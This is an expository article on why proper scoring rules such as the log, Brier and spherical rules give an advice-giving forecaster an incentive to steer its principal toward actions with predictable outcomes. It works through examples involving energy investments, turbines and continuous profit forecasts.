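# Why accuracy scoring rewards low-variance outcomes in action-conditional forecasts

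## What is an action-conditional forecast, and how is it scored?

An action-conditional forecast is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each possible action. For example, a company deciding whether to build a solar plant or a wind farm might ask an adviser how likely each is to turn a profit. The person or system that receives the forecasts and chooses an action is called the principal, a term from economics.

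Standard accuracy measures give a truthful forecaster a higher score, on average, when the outcome is nearly certain than when it is close to a coin toss. A weather forecaster cannot exploit this, since no forecast makes the weather more predictable, but an adviser can influence which action the principal takes. If the principal pays for accuracy, a forecaster who cares only about the score may therefore skew the forecasts to favour the action with the most predictable result, even if that result is a failure.

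The setting comes from the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for decision markets, which he first posted on April 25, 1996. *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes them as speculative markets that inform a particular decision by estimating its consequences. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) explains that in Hanson's 1999 version, the organiser runs an ordinary prediction market for each action and voids the markets on actions that nobody took. A bet on the profits of a wind farm that nobody built can't be settled, so voiding it is a natural choice. Hanson did not analyse how this arrangement would affect traders' incentives. In the markets that Chen and colleagues study, each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. A lone forecaster earns the score of its own forecast, which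 is enough to create the incentive to favour low-variance outcomes.

### Two actions, one observed outcome

Chen and colleagues use the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Let a profit be a success and a loss a failure. The forecaster reports:

| Action | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row adds up to one, but the columns need not, because one chance of success is conditional on building solar and the other on building wind. The principal uses a decision rule to choose an action from the reported table. The simplest is the max rule, which chooses the action with the highest reported chance of success, in this case solar. The company builds the solar plant, which makes a profit or a loss, and the principal scores the solar row against that outcome. The principal doesn't score the wind row, and the company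 never finds out whether 2/5 was a good estimate.

The max rule is a special case of maximizing expected value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers a principal who assigns a value to each combination of action and outcome and takes the action with the greatest expected value. This principal follows the max rule if a success is worth one unit, a failure is worth nothing and the actions cost the same. A decision rule can also be randomized, for instance by taking solar with a probability that rises with its reported chance of success.

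When a forecast influences policy, a single probability that things turn out well may have no correct value. Boeken and colleagues show this with a stylised epidemic. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, that distancing always works, and that its absence always brings many infections. Any forecast above one half then leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no number is correct. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one probability for a world with distancing and another for a world without it. The forecast still influences what the policy makers do, but both probabilities stay the same whatever the forecaster reports. A correct forecast therefore exists, though the forecaster may still not want to give it.

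### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a forecaster's score from the forecast and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) observe in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, so a lower score is better. The formulas below follow Gneiting and Raftery (2005), who treat it as a reward in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, so a higher score is better. Let r(outcome) be the reported probability of the outcome that occurred.

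- Log rule: ln r(outcome), the natural logarithm of that probability.
- Brier rule, for two outcomes: −(y − r)², where r is the reported chance of success and y is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure.
- Spherical rule: r(outcome) divided by the length of the vector r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

Waghmare and Ziegel trace the Brier rule to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, the log rule to I. J. Good in 1952, and the spherical rule to Thornton Roby's 1964 work in psychology.

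If the solar plant makes a profit, the log score for its row, (2/3, 1/3), is ln(2/3), about −0.405. The Brier score is −(1 − 2/3)² = −1/9, about −0.111. The spherical score is 2/3 divided by the length of the row, √(4/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.745, which gives about 0.894. If the plant makes a loss, the log, Brier and spherical scores are about −1.099, −0.444 and 0.447.

Raw scores from different scoring rules are not comparable because the rules use different scales. The two-outcome Brier score ranges from −1 to 0, and the spherical score from 0 to 1. The log score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore leave the log rule out of their formal definition, though they note that their results extend to it easily.

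Forecasts with more than two outcomes need the full form of the Brier rule, which Gneiting and Raftery write as minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the reported probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). On a two-outcome forecast, the full form counts the same error twice, once for success and once for failure, so the forecast for the profitable solar plant scores −2/9 instead of the one-number form's −1/9. Chen and colleagues use a third version, which adds one to the full form. This leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so on two-outcome forecasts they are still twice as large as in the one-number form.

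In a three-way forecast, the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the full Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5 to a profit, 0.3 to breaking even and 0.2 to a loss, and the plant makes a profit. The scores are −0.693 (log), −0.38 (full Brier) and 0.811 (spherical). If the forecaster had instead given 0.5 to breaking even and 0 to a loss, the log score would be the same, but the Brier score would fall to −0.5 and the spherical score to 0.707.

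All three rules are symmetric, meaning that relabelling the outcomes does not change the score. A forecaster who reports a 90 per cent chance of success and then sees a success gets the same score as one who reports a 90 per cent chance of failure and then sees a failure. The designer chooses whether a rule is symmetric. Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately, and they give a method for building asymmetric ones.

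### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

A forecaster deciding what to report does not yet know the outcome, so what counts is the expected score: the average of the possible scores, weighted by the forecaster's own beliefs. Let p be the true belief that the action will succeed and r the report. Under the Brier rule the expected score is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −p(1 − p) − (p − r)².

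The first term on the right does not contain r, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The second term is a penalty for the distance between report and belief. It is called the Brier rule's divergence, and it equals the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting something other than its belief. The penalty is zero only when r = p, so the forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its belief.

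The other two rules also give the highest expected score when the reported probability r equals the believed probability p. Under the log rule, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p. Under the spherical rule, the expected score is the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the belief and report vectors. This is greatest when the two vectors point in the same direction, and they must then be identical because the probabilities in each add up to one.

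For a forecaster who believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of success, three possible reports have these expected scores:

| Reported chance of success | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −0.693 | −0.250 | 0.707 |
| 2/3 (honest) | −0.637 | −0.222 | 0.745 |
| 9/10 | −0.838 | −0.277 | 0.699 |

When a forecast cannot affect the outcome, a scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that belief honestly has a higher expected score than any other report. The rule is merely proper if other reports may match the honest report's expected score but never exceed it. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a flat $5 payment, which is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to take care. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one score, which awards one point if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs. A forecaster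 who believes the chance of success is 2/3 can report 0.51 or 0.99 and expect the same score.

Gneiting and Raftery show that one natural-looking rule, the linear score, is not proper. It gives the forecaster r(outcome), the probability it assigned to what happened. A forecaster that believes the chance of success is 2/3 and reports r expects a score of (1 + r)/3, so it does best by claiming that success is certain. The logarithmic score removes this incentive to exaggerate by taking the logarithm of r(outcome), and the spherical score does so by dividing r(outcome) by the length of the vector of reported probabilities.

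### What changes when the forecast picks the action

These calculations hold p fixed while r varies. John McCarthy made this condition explicit in a 1956 paper that Waghmare and Ziegel credit with the first clear statement of propriety. Boeken and colleagues quote his assumption that neither forecaster nor principal "can influence the predicted event". The assumption fits his example. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so as to learn the weatherman's actual subjective probabilities. The client acts on the forecast, and the payoff depends on both the action and the weather. But the action doesn't affect the weather, so everyone can check the forecast against the same outcome whatever the client does.

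The energy company is in a different position. Its choice determines whether anyone will observe the fortunes of a solar plant or those of a wind farm, and its choice depends on the report. Let a be the action that the decision rule picks from the reported table. Under the Brier rule the forecaster's expected score is then

−pₐ(1 − pₐ) − (pₐ − rₐ)²,

where pₐ and rₐ are the belief and the report for that action. The penalty for misreporting the chosen row is still there. The first term, which is the honest expected score G for the Brier rule, was out of the forecaster's reach in McCarthy's problem. Now it depends on a, and the forecaster has a hand in a. The scoring formula is the same as before and so is its strict properness, but strict properness no longer guarantees an honest table.

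The principal can check very little of the table. Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational correctness, which concerns the actions the principal might take given the reports, from counterfactual correctness, which concerns the actions the reports have ruled out. Under the max rule, observational correctness covers only one row unless there are ties.

Dropping McCarthy's assumption also affects which scoring rules can be treated as equivalent. Waghmare and Ziegel treat two rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. This amount doesn't affect what a weather forecaster should report, because no report can make it larger. But if a forecaster can sway the choice of action, a bonus for success gives them a reason to favor actions that are more likely to succeed.

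Predicting how a forecaster will use this influence requires assumptions about its aims and knowledge. The forecaster maximizes its expected score, so it will not accept a lower expected score to reduce risk. It knows the decision rule and can work out which action any table would lead to. It is indifferent between a profit and a loss that bring the same score. Chen and colleagues likewise give their experts no preferences over the actions. They contrast this with a 2012 model by Craig Boutilier, in which the expert cares what the principal does and the principal has to compensate the expert for its losses. They also take the expert's beliefs as given, whereas McCarthy's weatherman could pay for experiments to improve them. Finally, the report affects the outcome only through the choice of action, as in the epidemic example with two forecasts.

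For a forecaster who believes the table above, the first term is −0.222 if the company builds solar and −0.240 if it builds wind. Solar has both the better chance of profit and the better expected score, so this forecaster gains nothing by misreporting under the max rule. The two agree here only by coincidence. The max rule ranks the actions by pₐ, while the forecaster's expected score depends on pₐ(1 − pₐ), which is just as small for an almost certain loss as for an almost certain profit.

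## Why does an honest forecaster expect a higher score when the outcome is nearly certain?

An honest forecaster who believes that an action will succeed with probability p expects a Brier score of −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 for a coin toss and −0.0475 for an action with a 95 per cent chance of success. Neither forecast could have been more accurate, given what the forecaster believed. The coin toss has a lower expected score only because its outcome is harder to predict. The log and spherical rules also give higher expected scores when the outcome is more certain, and this follows from the mathematics that makes them reward honesty.

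### Splitting the expected score

Let S(r, p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports r, G(p) = S(p, p) the honest expected score, and d(p, r) the divergence. Then

S(r, p) = G(p) − d(p, r).

This equation holds for any scoring rule, because d is defined as the remainder. If the rule is strictly proper, d is zero when r = p and positive for every other report. G depends only on the belief, so the report affects the expected score only through the divergence d.

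For the Brier rule with two outcomes, multiplying out the expected score gives −p + 2pr − r². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into the formula given earlier,

S(r, p) = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average outcome is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p).

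The variance of the outcome can easily lower the expected score more than misreporting does. Suppose a forecaster believes that an action has a 95 per cent chance of success but reports 80 per cent. Its expected score is −0.0475 − 0.0225 = −0.07, where the first term comes from the variance and the second from the misreporting. An honest forecaster who gives the solar plant a 2/3 chance of profit has an expected score of −0.222, a penalty more than three times as large.

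### Why strict properness makes G convex

For a fixed report, the expected score plotted against the belief p is a straight line. Under the Brier rule, the line for a report of 0.8 runs from −0.64 at p = 0, where failure is certain, to −0.04 at p = 1, where success is certain. Every possible report has its own line, and under a proper rule the honest report has the highest line at each belief p. G therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. If the curve lies strictly below every such line, except at the two ends, G is strictly convex.

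This reasoning also works in reverse. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex and the line for each report r touches G at p = r without crossing it. (They assume that scores are finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity if something happens that it called impossible.) They credit the version for a finite number of outcomes to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage, who published his account in 1971. With two outcomes and a smooth G, the theorem gives a recipe for the scores:

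- after a success: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- after a failure: G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′ is the slope of G. Substituting G(r) = −r(1 − r), whose slope is 2r − 1, gives the Brier scores −(1 − r)² and −r².

A strictly convex curve makes a score proper only if the line for each report also touches the curve without crossing it. Under the linear score, which is not proper, an honest forecaster expects p² + (1 − p)². This curve is strictly convex, but the line for the honest report crosses it, so at some probabilities another report has a higher expected score.

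Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster who believes p expects the same score as one who believes 1 − p. The belief 1/2 is halfway between these two beliefs, and G is strictly convex, so G is lower at 1/2 than at either of them. G is therefore lowest when the forecaster considers both outcomes equally likely, and it rises steadily as the forecaster becomes more certain of either one. With more than two outcomes, G is still lowest at equal probabilities, because averaging a belief over every possible relabelling of the outcomes gives equal probabilities. G is highest when the forecaster is certain of one outcome, because any other belief is a mixture of such certainties.

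Even without symmetry, a belief that lies between two others can never have the highest G of the three. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply this to forecasts that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The resulting chance of a run would match the prediction at three values, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. All three predictions are honest, but 60 lies between the other two, so under any strictly proper rule at least one of the others has a higher expected score. Under the Brier rule, 60 per cent has an expected score of −0.24, and the other two have −0.09 each.

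### Generalized entropy

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, define a measure of uncertainty for any decision problem. This measure, called generalized entropy, is the lowest expected loss that a person with a given belief can achieve. When the decision is which forecast to report and the rule is proper, the best choice is the honest forecast, so generalized entropy is minus G.

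| Rule | Honest expected score, G(p) | Divergence, d(p, r) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) |
| Brier | −p(1 − p) | (r − p)² |
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | G(p) × (1 − cos θ) |

In the last row, θ is the angle between the vectors of believed and reported probabilities. With more than two outcomes, G is the sum of p ln p over the outcomes for the log rule, one less than the sum of p² for the full Brier rule, and the square root of the sum of p² for the spherical rule.

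Under the log rule, minus G is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of binary digits per outcome that an efficient code needs to record a long run of outcomes. A fair coin needs one digit per toss, and an event with a 95 per cent chance needs about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

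Authors use different sign conventions for entropy. Gneiting and Raftery call G itself "generalized entropy", so in their paper a higher value means a more predictable outcome.

The same pattern holds when the outcome is a quantity, such as the profit in dollars. Such forecasts are often scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier rule to the question "will the profit be at most x?" for every x and adds up the results. An honest forecaster's expected penalty, the score's generalized entropy, is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast distribution. For a normal distribution, this is about 0.56 standard deviations. Doubling the spread of a project's possible profits therefore doubles the expected penalty, regardless of the average profit.

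### Risk aversion is not the cause

The forecaster here tries only to maximize its average score, so its preference for predictable outcomes isn't a dislike of risk. An unpredictable outcome doesn't always make the score risky, either. An honest forecaster scores −(1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. These differ by 2p − 1, so the variance of the score is p(1 − p)(2p − 1)², which is zero when p = 1/2.

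| Believed chance of success | Score after success | Score after failure | Expected score | Variance of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0 | cannot occur | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss has the most uncertain outcome in the table, but it always scores −0.25. The action with a 90 per cent chance of success has a higher expected score, but a one-in-ten chance of scoring −0.81. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score would choose the 90 per cent action, while one that wanted above all to avoid a very bad score would choose the coin toss. Risk aversion can therefore sometimes counteract the preference for predictable outcomes.

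### A sure failure scores as well as a sure success

The preference for a nearly certain outcome holds even when that outcome is bad. Suppose the energy company could also build a tidal plant, and the forecaster believes it has only a 2 per cent chance of making a profit. An honest forecast for the tidal plant has an expected Brier score of −0.0196, far better than the −0.222 for the solar plant, even though the solar plant will probably make a profit.

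The forecaster's expected score depends on how certain the outcome is, whether that outcome is a profit or a loss. If new evidence raised the tidal plant's chance of profit from 2 to 98 per cent, the expected score would stay the same. If the evidence raised it only to 50 per cent, the plant would become a better investment, but the expected score would fall to −0.25.

A designer can give the forecaster a stake in success by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) note in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that two rules that differ only by such a payment have the same divergence. With two outcomes, the payment adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without changing its curvature.

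### Ignorance lowers the expected score too

The p in G(p) is the forecaster's belief. It may be near one half because the outcome is close to a coin toss, or because the forecaster knows too little about the action to make a more confident forecast.

Suppose the company is considering a new type of reactor. The forecaster thinks the design is equally likely to be sound, with a 95 per cent chance of profit, or flawed, with a 5 per cent chance. It therefore puts the overall chance of profit at 50 per cent, and if it reports this honestly, it expects a Brier score of −0.25. If it knew whether the design was sound, it would expect −0.0475 in either case. So 0.0475 of the expected penalty comes from chance, and the other 0.2025 comes from not knowing whether the design is sound.

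Machine learning researchers call these two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) defines the aleatoric part as the expected loss that remains when the learner knows the true probabilities, and the epistemic part as the expected reduction in loss from learning them. Under the Brier rule, the epistemic part is the average squared difference between the true probability and the forecast. For the reactor, this is 0.45² = 0.2025. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) finds that every proper scoring rule has a decomposition of this kind.

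Convexity guarantees that the epistemic part is never negative. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof, applied here to the reactor. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the design is sound or flawed has to make one report for both cases. That report's expected score is the average of its expected scores in the two cases. In each case, a forecaster who knew the design and reported honestly would expect to score at least as high. Knowing more therefore cannot lower the honest expected score on average.

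This usefully rewards a forecaster for investigating an action before reporting on it. But if the forecaster cannot investigate, a familiar action tends to have a higher G than an unfamiliar one, even if their true chances of success are the same. A principal cannot tell from a report of 50 per cent which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

A forecaster's ignorance lowers the score it expects only if the forecaster recognises that ignorance. Suppose the true chance of success is 60 per cent and the forecaster is wrongly convinced that it is 95 per cent. It expects a score of −0.0475, but on average it will score −0.24 − 0.1225 = −0.3625. A forecaster choosing between actions goes by the score it expects, so it may favour an action because it is overconfident about the outcome. Active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act, includes a similar self-assessment. *Decision, Inference,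 and Information* describes an agent that applies the log score to its own beliefs, and the expected value of that score measures how certain the agent is.

### Predictability also improves a track record

Past scores also depend on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the events were. If one forecaster says "50 per cent" 100 times and sees 50 successes, and another says "95 per cent" 100 times and sees 95, both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they said. But the first has an average Brier score of −0.25 and the second has −0.0475.

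Statisticians have long divided the average Brier penalty into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part compares each forecast with how often success followed it, and the refinement part measures how much outcomes varied among cases with the same forecast. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the same division works for every proper scoring rule it considers. For the two forecasters above, the calibration part is zero, so the refinement part is the whole penalty. In a record of repeated forecasts, the refinement part corresponds to generalized entropy, but it is calculated from observed frequencies instead of beliefs.

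A weather forecaster can achieve good refinement through skill, by identifying in advance the days when rain is very likely or very unlikely. A forecaster can also achieve it by working somewhere with steady weather. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters face the same situations. Meteorologists can arrange this by having everyone forecast the same days at the same places. But an adviser whose reports influence which action is taken also influences which situations it is scored on.

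### What strict properness does and does not guarantee

Proper scoring rules are meant to prevent gaming. Waghmare and Ziegel write that Brier wanted, in 1950, a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In the setting he designed it for, the Brier rule meets that aim, because a forecaster who believes p expects a higher score from reporting p than from reporting any different r, or S(p, p) > S(r, p).

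That inequality compares different reports under one belief, not S(p, p) with S(p′, p′), the honest scores for two different beliefs. An adviser who can influence the decision has to compare those honest scores, but a weather forecaster never has to. Grünwald and Dawid exclude the comparison from their theory, much as McCarthy did, by supposing that "Nature takes no account of the action chosen".

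No strictly proper rule can give an honest forecaster the same expected score for every belief. If two different beliefs have the same expected score, every mixture of them has a lower one, because G is strictly convex. A rule that pays the same for every honest belief, like the flat $5 payment, has a flat G, so it cannot be strictly proper.

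## How do the log, Brier and spherical rules differ in what they pay for certainty?

All three rules give an honest forecaster the lowest expected score for a coin toss and the highest for a certainty, but they spread the increase differently over the beliefs in between. With two outcomes, almost half of the increase under the log rule comes from beliefs above 90 per cent, compared with about a third under the Brier and spherical rules. With three or more outcomes, the rules can rank two actions differently by G, so the action a forecaster would most like to see chosen can depend on the rule.

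### A common scale

As an outcome goes from a coin toss to a certainty, G rises from −0.693 to 0 under the log rule, from −0.25 to 0 under the Brier rule and from 0.707 to 1 under the spherical rule. These ranges depend partly on the choice of units, since rescaling a strictly proper rule or adding a constant to it leaves it strictly proper. *Scoring Rules Education*, which discusses scoring rules in exams, credits this result to a 1963 paper by Toda. An examiner can use it to set the maximum score or the score for a student who gives every answer the same probability.

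The table below rescales each rule's scores so that an honest forecaster expects 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. Because the rules are symmetric, the figures for a belief of 0.9 also apply to a belief of 0.1.

| Believed chance of success | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.250 | 0.285 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.677 |
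| 0.99 | 0.919 | 0.960 | 0.966 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On this scale, the Brier column is (2p − 1)², the log column is one minus the Shannon entropy in bits, and the spherical column is (√(1 + (2p − 1)²) − 1)/(√2 − 1). For any probability between a coin toss and certainty, the spherical figure is the highest and the log figure is the lowest.

A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure receives 53 per cent of the available reward under the log rule, 64 per cent under the Brier rule and 68 per cent under the spherical rule. Moving from 90 per cent to certainty adds the remaining 47, 36 and 32 per cent. The last step, from 99 per cent to certainty, accounts for 8 per cent of the available reward under the log rule, compared with 4 per cent under the Brier rule and 3.4 per cent under the spherical rule.

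What matters to an adviser who can influence a decision is the difference in G between two actions. For the solar plant and the tidal plant, with chances of profit of 2/3 and 2 per cent, the difference is 0.78 under the log rule, 0.81 under the Brier rule and 0.80 under the spherical rule. The choice of rule hardly matters here, because one action is close to a coin toss and the other is close to a certainty. It matters more when both actions lie in the same part of the scale:

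| Believed chances of success | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.069 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

Of the three rules, the log rule gives a forecaster the least reason to care which action the principal takes when the outcomes of most available actions are close to 50-50, and the most reason when most are nearly certain. Switching rules moves the incentive to a different part of the probability scale but doesn't remove it. The size of the incentive in dollars also depends on how much the principal pays per point, which is a separate choice.

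### Why the log rule pays so much near certainty

The difference comes from the slope of G. In the recipe given in the previous section, the scores after a success and after a failure differ by G′(r), so the slope of G is the amount that the forecaster has riding on the outcome. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which studies luck and skill in prediction tournaments, calls this slope the "exposure" and gives it for the three rules:

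- log: ln(p/(1 − p))
- Brier: 2p − 1
- spherical: (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²)

As p approaches 1, the Brier and spherical slopes both approach 1, while the log slope grows without limit. The log slope is unbounded because the log score's penalty is unbounded, so a forecaster who reports certainty scores infinitely worse if wrong than if right.

On the common scale, the three slopes are almost equal at 90 per cent, at 3.2 for the log and Brier rules and 3.0 for the spherical rule. Closer to certainty, the Brier slope rises to at most 4 and the spherical slope to about 3.4, but the log slope reaches 6.6 at 99 per cent and 10 at 99.9 per cent. Each further percentage point of confidence therefore adds much more to the expected score under the log rule.

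*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) plots the same quantity for the log and Brier rules and interprets it as how much the designer values precision at each probability. On this reading, a designer who picks the log rule cares most about precision near 0 and 1, while one who picks the Brier rule cares about it more evenly across the range. To make the plots comparable, the paper divides the log score by 2 ln 2, which gives G the same range under the log rule as under the full Brier rule.

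Under the log rule, the reward for certainty stays finite even though its slope becomes infinite. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) point out in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* that Shannon entropy is finite although the log score has no bound. An honest forecaster who is 99.9 per cent sure scores −6.9 if the unlikely outcome occurs, but expects this only once in a thousand times, so the possibility lowers the expected score by only 0.007.

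The steep slope does mean that a small remaining doubt reduces the reward relatively more under the log rule. Let q be a small remaining chance of being wrong. On the common scale, an honest forecaster falls short of the full reward by about 4q under the Brier rule and 3.4q under the spherical rule. Under the log rule, the shortfall is about q × log₂(2.718/q), which shrinks more slowly than q does. When q is one in a million, the log shortfall is more than five times the Brier shortfall, though both are tiny.

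### Many possible outcomes

The energy company might want to know which of its n turbines will fail first. The outcome is least predictable when each turbine has a 1/n chance of failing first. Moving from that case to certainty raises G by ln n under the log rule, 1 − 1/n under the full Brier rule and 1 − 1/√n under the spherical rule.

| Number of outcomes | Log | Full Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
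| 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 0.968 |

Under the Brier and spherical rules, the rise in expected score from equally likely outcomes to a certain one never exceeds 1, but under the log rule it keeps growing as outcomes are added. If a principal pays a fixed number of dollars per point, having 1,000 outcomes instead of two puts about ten times as much money at stake under the log rule, but only about twice as much under the full Brier rule. The stakes also depend on how the principal draws up the list of outcomes, which a later section covers.

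The rules also divide the rise in reward differently. Suppose a forecaster starts with 1,000 equally likely turbines and narrows them to 100, then 10, then 1. The table gives each step's share of the total reward.

| Equally likely turbines | Log | Full Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 100 | 33% | 1% | 7% |
| From 100 to 10 | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| From 10 to 1 | 33% | 90% | 71% |

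The log rule gives the same reward, ln 10, for every tenfold narrowing, whether from 1,000 equally likely turbines to 100 or from ten to one. Under the Brier rule, G depends on the sum of squared probabilities, which is 0.001 for 1,000 equally likely turbines, 0.1 for ten and 1 for one. About 90% of the reward for narrowing from 1,000 turbines to one therefore comes from going from ten to one.

With two outcomes, the largest share of the reward for approaching certainty was under the log rule. Part of that pattern reverses with 1,000 turbines. A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure of one turbine, and divides the remaining 1 per cent equally among the others, lacks 1.8 per cent of the reward under the log rule and 2.0 per cent under the Brier rule. The last step to certainty adds no fewer points under the log rule than it did with two outcomes, but it is a smaller share of the total because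 the log rule gives so many points for ruling out most of the list.

An adviser scored by the log rule gains a good deal from an action that cuts the number of turbines that might fail from a hundred to ten. An adviser scored by the Brier rule gains little from that action, and much more from one after which a particular turbine is almost sure to fail.

### Outcomes on a continuous scale

When the outcome is a number, such as next year's profit, the forecast is a probability density: a curve whose area over any range gives the probability of that range. The log score is then the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome. For a bell-shaped normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an honest forecaster expects a log score of

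−ln σ − 1.419.

Halving σ adds 0.693 to the expected log score, no matter how small σ already is, so the expected score has no maximum. Stating profits in another currency shifts every expected score by the same amount, so the difference between two actions does not change.

The continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier rule at every threshold, differs in that it cannot exceed zero. As the previous section noted, an honest forecaster's expected score is −½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E is the average. For a normal distribution this equals −σ/√π, or about −0.564σ, which rises toward zero as σ shrinks.

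| Standard deviation of profit ($ million) | Expected log score | Expected continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.72 | −5.64 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3.19 | −0.01 |

Reducing the profit's standard deviation from $10 million to $1 million raises the continuous ranked probability score by about 5.1, and reducing it further can add at most another 0.56. Under the log rule, each tenfold reduction adds 2.3, so a forecaster gains as much from reducing the standard deviation from $100,000 to $10,000 as from reducing it from $10 million to $1 million.

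For continuous outcomes, the log score has no upper limit, and whether the Brier score has one depends on how the rule is extended to them. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) lists versions of the Brier and spherical rules that replace probabilities with densities. For a normal distribution, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.282/σ under the density version of the Brier rule and the square root of that under the spherical version. Both grow without limit as σ shrinks, and once σ is small they grow faster than the log score. With a finite list of outcomes, the Brier and spherical scores are bounded because no probability can exceed 1, but a density has no such limit. The continuous ranked probability score stays bounded because it uses the probability of falling below each threshold, which cannot exceed 1.

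Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, note that when the continuous ranked probability score is averaged over many forecasts, the most uncertain cases dominate the average. To correct this, they construct a scaled version whose expected score under an honest forecast is −1 − ½ ln E|X − X′|. Each tenfold narrowing of the outcome then adds about 1.15, half as much as under the log rule, and the score no longer has an upper limit. A principal who adopts the scaled version to compare models more fairly therefore also gives an adviser an unlimited reward for narrowing the outcome.

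Both scores belong to a family in which G is a decreasing convex function of E|X − X′|, the average distance between two draws. Because the function is convex, reducing this distance by one dollar raises G at least as much when the outcome is already predictable as when it is not. The function is linear for the ordinary continuous ranked probability score, so each dollar of reduction raises G by the same amount. Every other member of the family rewards the last dollar of reduction more than the first.

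### Do the rules rank actions alike?

When statisticians compare how scoring rules rank forecasts, they usually look at imperfect forecasts of the same event. Du considers two forecasters who have the right average but misjudge the spread by the same factor, one too wide and the other too narrow. The log rule gives a better expected score to the forecaster with the wider spread, the continuous ranked probability score gives a better one to the forecaster with the narrower spread, and the spherical rule gives both the same expected score. Those differences come from the penalty for misreporting, whereas an adviser's preference between actions depends on G.

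With two outcomes, all symmetric strictly proper rules rank the actions in the same order, because G is higher the further an action's chance of success is from one half.

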